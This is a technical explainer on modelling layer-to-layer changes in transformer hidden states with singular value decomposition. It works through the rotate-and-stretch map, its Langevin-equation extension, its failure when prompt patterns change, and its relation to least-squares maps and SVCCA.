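# Using singular value decomposition to model how neural network representations change across layers

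## What is being decomposed when layers are described by singular values?

Singular value models use a set of directions and stretching factors to describe how a neural network's internal vectors change from one layer to the next. A layer is one step in the network's computation. It takes in a vector, combines its numbers using weights fixed in training, and outputs a new vector. Most studies of this kind use language models that are transformers, the architecture behind current chatbots. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector that changes at every layer. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, has 24 layers, and each of its hidden states is a list of 1,024 numbers.

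### The residual stream, and depth as time

A transformer layer does not replace the hidden state it receives. It computes a contribution and adds it:

x(ℓ + 1) = x(ℓ) + F(x(ℓ))

x(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, and F is the next layer's computation. F consists of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token alone (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026). The skip connection carries x(ℓ) unchanged to the sum. The running total is called the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) define in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all previous layers. After the last layer, a normalisation and one more matrix turn the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2, Llama,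 Pythia and Qwen use this plain sum, but some newer models do not. For example, *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with four parallel streams and learned mixing between them.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no privileged basis. Rotating every vector in it, and rotating the matrices that interact with it to match, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. The 1,024 coordinates of a GPT-2 state therefore have no special significance, which is a good reason to look for directions in the data instead.

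Because every layer outputs a vector of the same length, the successive states of one token trace a path through a single space. *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (Sarfati, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats the layer number as if it were time and studies these paths as a physicist would study drifting particles. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) does much the same with methods from neuroscience. The idea of treating layers as steps in time is older than transformers. The equation above looks like one small time step in solving a differential equation numerically, with F as the velocity.

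The analogy is inexact in two ways. Each layer has its own weights, so the law of motion changes at every step. Also, as *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) notes, the attention part of F depends on the states of other tokens, so a token's present state does not by itself determine its next one. A model based only on the last token's state therefore lacks some of the input, which is why Sarfati and colleagues include a random term in their equation of motion, although the network itself is deterministic.

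### The state matrix

Researchers can study many paths at once by running many prompts through the network and keeping one hidden state per prompt after a chosen layer. These vectors form the columns of the state matrix M. Sarfati and colleagues cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens, ran about 3,000 to 14,000 of them through GPT-2 medium, and kept the state of each chunk's last token, the only one the model uses to predict the next word. This gives one matrix per layer, with 1,024 rows and thousands of columns.

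The choice of token affects the singular values. The first token of a prompt often has a vector with a very large norm, and *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that one such vector can dominate the largest singular value even when the other vectors point in different directions. A matrix of last-token states mostly avoids this problem.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as M = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the columns of V; Σ is diagonal, with non-negative singular values in falling order. Take four prompts and a toy network whose hidden states have three coordinates:

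| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Coordinate 2 | 11 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Coordinate 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Its decomposition comes out in round numbers:

| Singular value (Σ) | Direction (column of U) | Prompt pattern (column of V) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
| 10 | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | (½, ½, −½, −½) |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | (½, −½, ½, −½) |

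To rebuild prompt 1, we multiply each singular value by the prompt's entry in its pattern and move that far along its direction, which means 10 along the first, 5 along the second and 1 along the third. The sum is (6, 8, 0) + (−4, 3, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (2, 11, 1), as in the first table.

For hidden states, U holds the main directions of the cloud of vectors and is called the singular basis here. Σ measures how far the cloud extends along each direction. A singular value divided by the square root of the number of prompts is the root-mean-square coordinate along its direction. V holds the prompt patterns, which describe how strongly each prompt loads on each direction. U and Σ don't show which prompt lies where in the cloud. In papers that put one prompt per row, U and V swap roles.

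The SVD also has a geometric interpretation. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* explains that a matrix acts on a vector by rotating it, stretching it along the axes, and rotating it again (either rotation may include a reflection). The same post explains that keeping only the *k* largest singular values gives the closest possible matrix of rank *k*, which makes the SVD useful for compression. In the toy example, dropping the singular value 2 moves each state by a distance of 1.

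### Centring, and what the first direction is

Dropping the value 10 as well would put all four prompts at their average, (6, 8, 0). The largest singular value in the example therefore has nothing to do with how the prompts differ. Centring subtracts the average from every column before the decomposition. The singular values are then 10, 2 and 0, and the first direction is (−0.8, 0.6, 0), which separates prompts 1 and 2 from prompts 3 and 4.

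The toy numbers make the first direction coincide exactly with the mean. In real data the match is approximate, and Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, work out when it is close. Write m for the mean, N for the number of prompts and M_c for the centred matrix. Then

MMᵀ = M_cM_cᵀ + N m mᵀ

so the mean enters as one extra term, pulling the first singular direction towards m. Their bound implies that the sine of the angle between that direction and the mean is at most the spread (standard deviation) along the widest centred direction divided by the length of m. Kim and You add that the condition gets easier to meet as N grows. That is doubtful for prompts drawn from one source, since the squared singular values of M_c grow in proportion to N too. What counts is the length of the mean against the spread.

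In language models, the mean state is long relative to individual states. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) took last-token states for 169 similar prompts and found that their mean was 0.950 times as long as a typical state; for randomly oriented vectors, this ratio would be near zero. After centring, the widest direction held 31 percent of the remaining variance. With these figures, and assuming states of roughly equal length, the bound puts the first uncentred direction within about 11 degrees of the mean. The prompts were nearly identical, so states from more varied text should be less closely aligned, but other work also suggests that the mean is large. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) centres its data because transformer representations have a large common mean, and Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict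 Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, compute every metric after centring.

Papers still differ in whether and how they centre the states. *HARP* (2025) takes the first singular vector of uncentred states as a layer's "universal representation", which by the argument above is probably little more than the direction of the average state. Sarfati and colleagues also decompose the states without centring them, and omit the leading singular values from their plot for clarity. Fernando and Guitchounts subtract a single mean computed over all layers, so changes in the mean from layer to layer remain in their data. For a map between two layers, the usual remedy is to subtract each layer's own mean, which amounts to fitting a matrix plus a constant offset (an affine map).

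### Four things with singular values

Researchers apply the SVD to hidden states and to other objects, and what the singular values measure depends on the object.

A second object is a linear map between layers, a matrix A fitted so that A times an earlier layer's states is as close as possible to a later layer's states. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (Quemy, 2026) fits one such matrix, with an offset, for every step in depth. The singular values of this matrix are gains, so a value of 2 means that the map doubles the component of its input along a certain direction. The singular values of a state matrix instead measure spread at one depth, and they would grow if more prompts were added.

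The third is the Jacobian J of a layer, the matrix of derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input. If the input changes by a small amount ε, the output changes by about Jε. The singular values of J are therefore also gains, but for small changes around a single input. With a skip connection, J is the identity matrix plus the derivatives of F, and those derivatives alone form the residual Jacobian. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) decomposes a variant of the Jacobian for three language models and translates the leading singular vectors into words from the vocabulary, which become intelligible only in the later layers.

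Kayal and Dashti (2026) contrast two kinds of map in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*. A Jacobian is accurate near one state and changes from input to input, while a fitted map is the single map that best fits all the data. For example, suppose a layer turns a number x into x + 0.1x². Its Jacobian is 1.2 at x = 1 and 1.6 at x = 3. The least-squares multiplier for those two inputs together is 1.28, which matches neither Jacobian.

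The fourth object is the weight matrix, which can be decomposed without any prompts. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tracks the leading singular vectors of weight matrices through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and finds smooth paths for some types of matrix and scattered ones for others. Weights determine what a layer could do to any vector, but not which vectors real text produces. The discussion below leaves weights out and covers hidden states, fitted maps and Jacobians.

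### The prediction that nothing changes

The skip connection makes neighbouring states alike because the next state is the current one plus the layer's contribution. How alike they are depends on the length of that contribution relative to the stream, and *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that this ratio shrinks in later layers. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) traces the effect to normalisation. Each layer receives a rescaled copy of the stream, so its contribution does not grow in proportion to the stream, and each addition changes the stream less as the stream's vector gets longer.

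High cosine similarity between layers is weaker evidence for this likeness than it looks, because a shared mean can make even the states of different prompts similar. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) finds cosine similarities above 95 percent between adjacent late layers, but among the 169 prompts of *Readable, Faithful, Used*, the states of different prompts at one layer had a median similarity of about 90 percent. Correlation across prompts is a better test because it removes the mean. Fernando and Guitchounts computed it for each coordinate in Llama 3.1 8B, measuring twice per layer, and found averages above 0.8 from the earliest layers on.

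Any proposed map should therefore be compared with the identity baseline, which needs no fitting and predicts that a hidden state does not change from one layer to the next. Kayal and Dashti measured this baseline on Qwen2.5-3B, with prompts from five exam subjects. Their fitted linear map missed the next state by 0.190 of its length on average, while the identity baseline missed by 0.245. The map removed 22 percent of the baseline's error, and that improvement is the evidence about how layers transform their input. Quemy builds the baseline into the score by measuring how much of the *step* x(ℓ + 1) − x(ℓ) a map explains, so that predicting no change scores zero.

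*Write Back the Δ* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that adjacent states in Gemma 3 1B are very similar, but that the small changes between them add up with depth. The identity is therefore an easier baseline to beat across ten layers than across one.

### Predicting a cloud and predicting a point

If the next layer swapped the states of prompts 2 and 3 among the four toy prompts and left the other two alone, the cloud would be unchanged. It would have the same mean, directions and singular values, and only V would differ. A map built from U and Σ alone, such as the rotate-and-stretch map, would predict no change. Its prediction for the cloud would be perfect, but its predictions for prompts 2 and 3 would each be wrong by 10.2, slightly more than the length of the mean.

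A real layer is unlikely to shuffle prompts so neatly, but measurements do show a gap between the two kinds of success. Sarfati and colleagues report that predicted and true positions agree "at the ensemble level". Quemy directly compared averages with individuals in Pythia-160M, using hidden states averaged over all positions that precede a given word and then single hidden states. The best affine map missed about 3 percent of the step for averaged states and a median of 17 percent for individual states. The error is smaller for averaged states because averaging over contexts cancels much of what a layer does in response to one particular text.

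## How are two decompositions turned into a map between layers?

The rotate-and-stretch map turns the main directions of the cloud of states at one layer onto those at a later layer, and rescales each by the ratio of the corresponding singular values. Sarfati and colleagues arrived at it by comparing the decompositions of GPT-2 medium's states across layers. The main directions turned gradually with depth, and the singular values grew. A single state may turn and stretch roughly as the whole cloud does, in which case the decompositions at two layers would be enough to extrapolate that state from one to the other.

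### From a book to 24 bases

The data are the last-token states of the 50-token chunks of *Walden*. The chunks do not overlap, and their boundaries do not follow grammar, so most begin and end mid-sentence. One of the shorter samples Sarfati and colleagues print is "writer, first or last, a simple and sincere". Topics and final words vary from chunk to chunk.

Each chunk yields 24 vectors, one after each layer. The paths end before GPT-2's final normalisation, which is strongly non-linear because it divides a vector by the standard deviation of its own coordinates.

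An SVD at every layer gives 24 singular bases and 24 lists of singular values. The map uses both and discards the prompt patterns V. With uncentred states, the first direction at each layer should lie close to the average state. The histograms that Sarfati and colleagues print are consistent with this, because the coordinates along the first direction are all well away from zero and close to one another. Changes in the first direction across layers therefore mostly reflect how the average state moves.

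### Three operations on one state

Let t be the earlier layer and t + τ the later one. The model is

x(t + τ) = R(t + τ) Λ(t, τ) R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w(t, τ)

with R(t) = U(t), the singular basis at layer t, and Λ(t, τ) a diagonal matrix with entries σᵢ(t + τ)/σᵢ(t). The last term, w, is random. Without it, and with subscripts 1 and 2 for the two layers, the map is U₂Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹U₁ᵀ.

The factors act from right to left. Multiplying by R(t)ᵀ gives the state's coordinates along the main directions at layer t. Λ then multiplies each coordinate by the factor by which its singular value has grown, so a coordinate doubles if the cloud's extent along its direction has doubled. Finally, multiplying by R(t + τ) gives a vector with these new coordinates along the later layer's main directions, matching the first coordinate to the first direction, the second to the second, and so on.

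The map preserves each state's relative position. If a state lies half of the third singular value out along the third direction at one layer, the map places it half of the new third singular value out along the new third direction. For the states used in the decompositions, the map is exact only if every prompt keeps its relative position, which means that V is the same at both layers.

Nothing in this construction fits a matrix to pairs of earlier and later states, as a least-squares map does. One practical advantage is that the maps chain together exactly. Going from layer 5 to layer 10 and then from 10 to 15 gives the same prediction as going straight from 5 to 15, because the middle factors cancel:

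(U₃Σ₃Σ₂⁻¹U₂ᵀ)(U₂Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹U₁ᵀ) = U₃Σ₃Σ₁⁻¹U₁ᵀ

Least-squares maps fitted separately for each pair of layers do not generally have this property.

To cover every dimension of the model, the map needs at least as many prompts as there are dimensions. Λ divides by the earlier layer's singular values, so none of them may be zero, and a state matrix has no more non-zero singular values than it has columns, one for each prompt. Three thousand prompts are enough for the 1,024 dimensions of GPT-2 medium. With 1,000 prompts and a model of 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,096 singular values would be zero, and the map could cover at most 1,000 directions.

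Sarfati and colleagues describe their model as having "few parameters extracted from data". Whether that is fair depends on which parameters are counted. The random term needs only two numbers, but the bases need many more, since each set of 1,024 perpendicular directions takes 523,776 angles to specify. Together with the singular values, the bases for all 24 layers take about 12.6 million numbers, equal to roughly 3.5 percent of GPT-2 medium's 355 million weights.

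### A worked example

Suppose a network has two-dimensional states. At the earlier layer, the main directions are the coordinate axes, with singular values 4 and 1. At the later layer, the main directions are rotated 30° anticlockwise, and the singular values are 6 and 2. Where does the map send the state x = (2, 1)?

| Operation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates in the earlier basis | The basis is the axes, so nothing changes | 2 and 1 |
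| Stretch | 2 × 6/4 and 1 × 2/1 | 3 and 2 |
| Rebuild in the later basis | 3 × (0.866, 0.5) + 2 × (−0.5, 0.866) | (1.60, 3.23) |

Measured in singular values, the state starts at 2/4 = 0.5 along the first direction and 1/1 = 1 along the second, and it ends at the same values, 3/6 = 0.5 and 2/2 = 1. Written as a single matrix, the map has the rows (1.30, −1.00) and (0.75, 1.73).

An SVD determines each direction only up to its sign, because flipping the signs of a column of U and the matching column of V leaves the product UΣVᵀ unchanged. In the example, software could equally well return the later layer's second direction as (0.5, −0.866). The same method would then map the state to a different place, 3 × (0.866, 0.5) + 2 × (0.5, −0.866) = (3.60, −0.23). The cloud's extent in every direction would be the same either way, so we can't tell from the later layer's U and Σ which sign is right.

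Praveen, Boullé and Earls (2022) face the same ambiguity in *Principled interpolation of Green's functions learned from data*. They extract the main patterns of a physical system's response at several settings of a parameter, then estimate the patterns at unmeasured settings. Before estimating, they compare each pattern with its counterpart at a reference setting and flip its sign if their inner product is negative. This rule picks the right sign in the example because the second directions before and after a 30° turn have a positive inner product. It works as long as no direction turns by more than 90° between the layers being compared.

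Patterns can also swap ranks. Praveen and colleagues give the example of a vibration equation, the one-dimensional Helmholtz equation, whose two strongest patterns swap when the frequency parameter passes about 5. To handle this, they ignore rank and pair each pattern with the one at the smallest angle to it. Hidden states could have the same problem. If two singular values are close together at one layer, a small change can reverse their order at the next, and a map that pairs directions by rank would then send the component along one direction onto the other.

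### Why a deterministic network gets a random term

The random term w represents the rest of the prompt, which the model leaves out. Two chunks could have nearly the same last-token state after layer 10 but different earlier words. Attention in layer 11 would then change the two states differently, and no function of the last token's state alone could predict both changes.

By definition, w is everything the map gets wrong, so it probably includes more than the effect of missing context. It also includes any non-linearity in the layer's response to the last token's own state and any error from pairing the wrong directions. These errors would remain even if the rest of the prompt had no influence.

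To describe w, Sarfati and colleagues predict the states at each later layer from each earlier one and subtract the predictions from the true states. The 24 layers of GPT-2 medium give 276 such pairs. They then examine the distribution of the residuals along each coordinate, and summarise it as

wᵢ(t, τ) ~ N(0, αe^{λ(t + τ)})

with α ≈ 0.64 and λ ≈ 0.18. Each coordinate of the error is a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. The variance is the same for every coordinate, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. Quemy, who later tested these assumptions on Pythia models, sums them up as noise that is isotropic and independent of the state.

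With λ ≈ 0.18, the variance grows by about 20 percent per layer and doubles about every four layers. The variance depends only on the layer of arrival, t + τ, and not on the layer of departure. Taken literally, this means a prediction for layer 16 has the same error whether it starts from layer 15 or layer 4. This is unusual, because forecasts generally get worse with distance.

The meaning of α is less certain. It is probably the intercept of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the variance, so that the variance is e^{α + λ(t + τ)}. The printed formula instead makes α a multiplier, but Sarfati and colleagues report α ≈ −5.4 for Llama 2 7B, which would make every variance negative. For GPT-2, the printed formula gives a variance of about 5.6 at layer 12 and 48 at layer 24. If α is an intercept, the multiplier is e^{0.64} ≈ 1.9 and all the variances are about three times as large. The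 growth rate is the same under both readings.

### From steps to a continuous path

So far t and τ have been whole numbers. Sarfati and colleagues next treat them as continuous and let τ shrink towards zero, which turns the map into a Langevin equation. Physicists use such equations to describe a particle in a fluid that moves under a steady push (the drift) and many small random kicks (the noise).

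The derivation needs only first-order approximations. Write a dot for the rate of change with t. Over a short time τ,

R(t + τ) ≈ R + τṘ  and  Σ(t + τ) ≈ Σ + τΣ̇

The second of these gives Λ ≈ I + τΣ̇Σ⁻¹. The matrix Σ̇Σ⁻¹ is diagonal with entries σ̇ᵢ/σᵢ, the relative growth rates of the singular values. These are the rates of change of ln σᵢ, so with S = diag(ln σᵢ) the matrix is Ṡ. Multiplying the three factors, dropping terms in τ² and using RRᵀ = I gives

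R(t + τ) Λ(t, τ) R(t)ᵀ ≈ I + τ(ṘRᵀ + RṠRᵀ)

Over a short time, then, the map is the identity plus a small correction proportional to τ. Subtracting x(t) from both sides of the model leaves the correction as the drift:

dx = (ṘRᵀ + RṠRᵀ) x dt + √(αλe^{λt}) dW

Here W is a Wiener process, the mathematical model of Brownian motion. Over a time dt, each coordinate of dW is an independent normal draw with variance dt. If α is really an intercept, the expression under the root should be λe^{α + λt}.

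The two parts of the drift correspond to the two parts of the map. Differentiating RRᵀ = I shows that ṘRᵀ is antisymmetric, so it rotates a state without changing its length. RṠRᵀ is symmetric and stretches the state along the current main directions, at a separate rate for each direction.

To make the two-dimensional example continuous too, suppose that the two layers are neighbours and that the angle and the logarithms of the singular values change at constant rates between them. The turning rate is 30°, or 0.524 radians, per layer, and the stretching rates are ln 1.5 = 0.405 and ln 2 = 0.693. At the start, the drift matrix has the rows (0.405, −0.524) and (0.524, 0.693), and the state (2, 1) has velocity (0.29, 1.74). Keeping that velocity for the whole layer would take the state to (2.29, 2.74), but the map takes it to (1.60, 3.23). The velocity changes as the state and the basis move,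 so a simulation has to take small steps and recompute the drift at each one. The exact path passes through (2, 2) halfway and ends at (1.60, 3.23).

The derivation is less rigorous in its treatment of the noise term. In the original model, w has variance αe^{λ(t + τ)}, which doesn't vanish as τ goes to zero. The path would therefore have to jump by a finite amount in no time, which a continuous path can't do. The derivation instead uses the increase in variance over the interval, about αλe^{λt}τ, as the variance of the noise added during it.

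The continuous equation therefore models the error differently, and the difference is large for short steps. If we ignore the drift's effect on earlier noise, the noise accumulated over one layer has variance αe^{λ(t + 1)} − αe^{λt}, about a sixth of what the original formula gives for the same step. Over ten layers, the proportion is more than four fifths. The continuous version thus restores the usual pattern of predictions getting worse with distance.

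### Filling in the bases between layers

The drift contains R, Ṙ and Ṡ at every moment, but the bases and singular values are known only at the 24 layers, so simulating the equation requires interpolating between them. The singular values are ordinary numbers, so Sarfati and colleagues interpolate each one with a polynomial and differentiate it.

Bases are harder, because the average of two orthonormal bases is not orthonormal. In the example, averaging the first direction before and after the 30° turn gives the vector (0.933, 0.25), which has length 0.966. After a 90° turn, the average would have length 0.707. A state rebuilt from such directions would shrink midway along the path as an artifact of the averaging.

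The method that Sarfati and colleagues adopt uses the matrix logarithm. Let Q = U₁ᵀU₂ be the rotation that relates the two bases, and let s be the fraction of the way from t₁ to t₂. The interpolated basis is

U(s) = U₁ exp(s ln Q)

where exp and ln are the exponential and logarithm of matrices. At s = 0 this is U₁, and at s = 1 it is U₁Q = U₂. For a turn by an angle θ in the plane, ln Q has the rows (0, −θ) and (θ, 0), and exp(s ln Q) is a turn by sθ. Halfway through the example, the basis has turned by 15°. A rotation in 1,024 dimensions consists of turns in up to 512 mutually perpendicular planes, and the formula carries out the same fraction of each turn. The basis stays orthonormal throughout. Its rate of change also has a simple form, U ln Q/(t₂ − t₁), which supplies the Ṙ in the drift.

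If an odd number of singular vectors have the wrong sign, Q can become a reflection instead of a rotation, and a reflection has no real logarithm. If an even number do, Q is still a rotation, but by the wrong amount. In the example, flipping both later directions turns the 30° rotation into one of 150° the other way, which moves the halfway point from (2, 2) to (2, −2).

Praveen and colleagues use a more elaborate interpolation method. The set of orthonormal bases is a curved surface, so they choose the known basis nearest to the target and work in the flat space that touches the surface there (its tangent space). They project the other bases into this space, interpolate along straight lines, and return to the surface by making the columns orthonormal again. Sarfati and colleagues call this method rigorous but reject it for their own work because it takes a lot of computation and can introduce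 discontinuities, which cause trouble when solving the equation numerically. They consider the matrix logarithm an accurate enough approximation.

The choice affects the path. With the earlier basis as the starting point, the tangent-space recipe puts the halfway basis of the example at 14.0° instead of 15°. Interpolating the singular values linearly, from 4 to 6 and from 1 to 2, also changes the halfway position, from (2, 2) to (2.03, 2.10). No measurement could decide between these answers, because the continuous path is a smooth curve drawn through predictions at whole-numbered layers, and positions between layers have no meaning in the network. GPT-2 does compute one intermediate state inside each layer, after attention and before the feed-forward network, but the interpolation does not use it, and there is no reason for the halfway point to match it.

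### The equation for the whole cloud

The Langevin equation describes one state at a time. Its counterpart for the cloud is the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how the density of states changes with depth. Let P(x, t) be the probability density at position x and layer t, and write B(t) for the drift matrix ṘRᵀ + RṠRᵀ. Then

∂P/∂t = −∇·(B(t) x P) + ½ αλe^{λt} ∇²P

The left side is the rate at which the density at a fixed position changes. The first term on the right accounts for drift, which carries states into and out of the neighbourhood of that position. The second accounts for diffusion, in which random noise spreads states from crowded regions into emptier ones. This spreading is faster at later layers because the noise grows.

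Nobody could solve this equation on a grid in 1,024 dimensions, since even two grid points per dimension would make 2¹⁰²⁴ of them. There are two practical routes. One is to simulate many paths of the Langevin equation and look at where they end up. The other takes advantage of the linear drift. If the cloud is normally distributed at the start, it remains so, and its mean m and covariance matrix C are all that one needs to follow:

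dm/dt = Bm  and  dC/dt = BC + CBᵀ + αλe^{λt} I

In these equations, the rotate-and-stretch map turns U₁ into U₂ and Σ₁ into Σ₂, so the drift alone already makes the predicted cloud as wide as the real one in every direction. Adding the noise then makes it too wide.

Real residuals avoid this because they are not independent of the predictions. The predicted and true clouds have the same average squared length, which is possible only if the residuals tend to point back towards the origin. In the toy example with four prompts, when a layer swaps prompts 2 and 3, the map predicts that prompt 2 stays at (2, 11, −1), but its true state is (10, 5, 1). The residual is (8, −6, 2). Its inner product with the prediction is −52, which is minus half its squared length of 104, so adding it leaves the length of the state unchanged. Adding a random vector of the same length, drawn independently of the state,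 would raise the squared length by 104 on average.

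## What must be true for that map to be right?

The rotate-and-stretch map predicts every prompt's later state exactly only if the prompt patterns V are the same at both layers. In Sarfati and colleagues' geometric description, extrapolation would be exact if the cloud of states turned and stretched like a solid, but real states also move around within the cloud. They model the size of the resulting error with a random term fitted to measured residuals. The algebra below shows what that size depends on, and derivations that name no source are original.

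### The error when prompts change places

Applying the map to the earlier state matrix M₁ = U₁Σ₁V₁ᵀ gives

U₂Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹U₁ᵀ · U₁Σ₁V₁ᵀ = U₂Σ₂V₁ᵀ

The true later states are M₂ = U₂Σ₂V₂ᵀ, so prediction and truth differ only in V. Write v₁ᵢ and v₂ᵢ for the i-th prompt pattern at the two layers. Both are unit vectors, so the squared distance between them is 2(1 − v₁ᵢ·v₂ᵢ). The squared error, added up over all prompts and coordinates, is

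E = 2 Σᵢ σ₂ᵢ²(1 − v₁ᵢ·v₂ᵢ)

where Σᵢ means a sum over i. A direction whose pattern persists adds nothing to the error. If its new pattern is unrelated to the old one, it adds 2σ₂ᵢ², and if the pattern has changed sign, it adds 4σ₂ᵢ². Predicting zero for every state would cost only σ₂ᵢ² per direction. The map therefore beats that very crude guess only if the average of v₁ᵢ·v₂ᵢ, weighted by σ₂ᵢ², is above one half.

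The map can be badly wrong, as an example with two prompts and two coordinates shows. Let M₁ have the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), and M₂ the rows (0, 6) and (2, 0). At both layers, the main directions are the coordinate axes. The singular values go from 4 and 1 to 6 and 2, so the map multiplies the first coordinate by 1.5 and the second by 2.

| | Earlier state | Predicted later state | True later state |
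|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | (4, 0) | (6, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Prompt B | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (6, 0) |

The map predicts the two true points but assigns each to the wrong prompt. The squared error is 40 for each prompt, or 80 in total. Predicting zero for both prompts would give a total of 40.

This layer is linear, since it multiplies each state by the matrix with rows (0, 6) and (0.5, 0), but the rotate-and-stretch map still fails for it. For the map to work, a linear layer A must also send the main directions of the earlier cloud to perpendicular directions and keep them in the same order from widest to narrowest. This layer breaks the second condition because the wider direction becomes the narrower one.

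A smaller change can break the first rule. Suppose a layer adds the second coordinate to the first and changes nothing else. Prompt A stays at (4, 0), and prompt B moves from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The images of the two axes are no longer perpendicular. The map's squared error is 1.2, compared with 1 for the identity baseline.

### Why the cloud comes out right anyway

The second moments of a cloud are the averages of the products of its coordinates, which M₂M₂ᵀ collects (up to division by the number of prompts). For the predicted states the same product is

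(U₂Σ₂V₁ᵀ)(U₂Σ₂V₁ᵀ)ᵀ = U₂Σ₂²U₂ᵀ = M₂M₂ᵀ

V₁ cancels, so the predicted cloud has exactly the right spread in every direction, no matter how wrong the individual predictions are. Shuffling the columns of M₂ before decomposing it would even give the same map. The predicted and true spreads match because of how the map is constructed, so the match provides no information about the layer. The match is exact for the prompts used in the decompositions and approximate for new prompts from the same source.

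The cloud's finer shape, such as lopsidedness or separate clumps, can still come out wrong, and so can its mean if the data are uncentred. Subtracting each layer's mean before the decomposition and adding the later layer's mean back afterwards corrects the mean. If the cloud is normally distributed, no other property can then come out wrong.

Centring also changes how good the map looks for individual prompts. In the earlier toy example, a layer swapped prompts 2 and 3 out of four. The swap preserves the first pattern, with singular value 20, but replaces the patterns with singular values 10 and 2 with unrelated ones, so the error formula gives 2(100 + 4) = 208. Without centring, the map seems to explain 59 percent of the four states' total squared length of 504, but 400 of that total comes from the mean. After centring, the total is 104, and the map's error is twice that of predicting the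 mean for every prompt. The mean state is long in language models, so percentages computed without centring will usually overstate how well the map fits individual prompts.

### The least-squares map keeps the pairing

The least-squares map A minimises the squared error between AM₁ and M₂. Setting the derivative with respect to A to zero gives A M₁M₁ᵀ = M₂M₁ᵀ. Substituting the two decompositions and solving for A gives

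A = U₂Σ₂(V₂ᵀV₁)Σ₁⁻¹U₁ᵀ

This is the rotate-and-stretch map with an extra factor, C = V₂ᵀV₁, in the middle. The entry of C in row i and column j is v₂ᵢ·v₁ⱼ, the overlap between a later pattern and an earlier one, and it determines how much of the earlier direction j goes into the later direction i. The rotate-and-stretch map assumes that C is the identity matrix. In the two-prompt example, C has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and including it makes the map equal to the true layer.

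The residuals of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with anything linear in the earlier states, so the error of the rotate-and-stretch map splits into two parts that simply add:

E = E_LS + ‖Σ₂(C − I)‖²

E_LS is the error of the least-squares map, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. The first part comes from everything that no linear map of the last token's state could capture, including non-linearity and the influence of the other tokens. The second part is the error added by assuming that directions keep their ranks and patterns. Sarfati and colleagues' random term contains both parts, but only the first is a property of the network.

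The least-squares map also has a weakness, which can be seen in a single coordinate. Suppose the coordinate's centred values at the two layers have correlation ρ across prompts. The rotate-and-stretch map multiplies the earlier value by σ₂/σ₁, while the least-squares map multiplies it by ρσ₂/σ₁.

| Correlation ρ | Error, rotate-and-stretch | Error, least squares | Predicted variance, least squares |
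|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 19% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% | 25% |
| 0 | 200% | 100% | 0% |

All the percentages are shares of the true later variance, and the rotate-and-stretch map always predicts 100 percent of it. Least squares predicts individual states more accurately by keeping its predictions closer to the average, which makes its predicted cloud too narrow. The two maps are nearly equivalent when the correlation is high, but they diverge as it falls. The rotate-and-stretch map is therefore better for producing a realistic-looking cloud, while least squares is better for predicting where a particular state goes.

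### Canonical correlations

The matrix C is also the basis of an older method of comparing layers, canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of the coordinates at one layer and a weighted sum at another that correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

For centred data, these correlations are the singular values of C. Any weighted sum of the earlier coordinates, evaluated on every prompt, is a combination V₁p of the earlier prompt patterns, and any weighted sum of the later coordinates is a combination V₂q of the later patterns. If p and q have unit length, so do V₁p and V₂q, and their correlation is the inner product qᵀV₂ᵀV₁p = qᵀCp. Its largest possible value is the first singular value of C, and the later pairs give the remaining singular values. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity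 of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, state the same fact for any orthonormal bases of the two layers' data. They put one example per row, so their U corresponds to V here.

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, apply an SVD before CCA because CCA ignores how much variance each direction carries. They keep enough singular directions at each layer to explain 99 percent of the variance, run CCA on those directions, and use the average correlation as a similarity score. For example, they compare a 50-dimensional layer with two 200-dimensional layers that both contain its 50 dimensions. The additional 150 dimensions are noise in one layer and carry useful information in the other. CCA returns the same correlations in both cases, but applying the SVD first distinguishes them if the noise is weak.

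The rotate-and-stretch map can fail even when the SVCCA score is perfect. CCA can recombine the patterns freely, but the map works only if each pattern stays where it is. When prompts 2 and 3 trade places in the toy example, the two centred patterns swap, both canonical correlations are 1, and the map does twice as badly as predicting the mean. SVCCA is better understood as measuring how well a linear map could do if it could use C.

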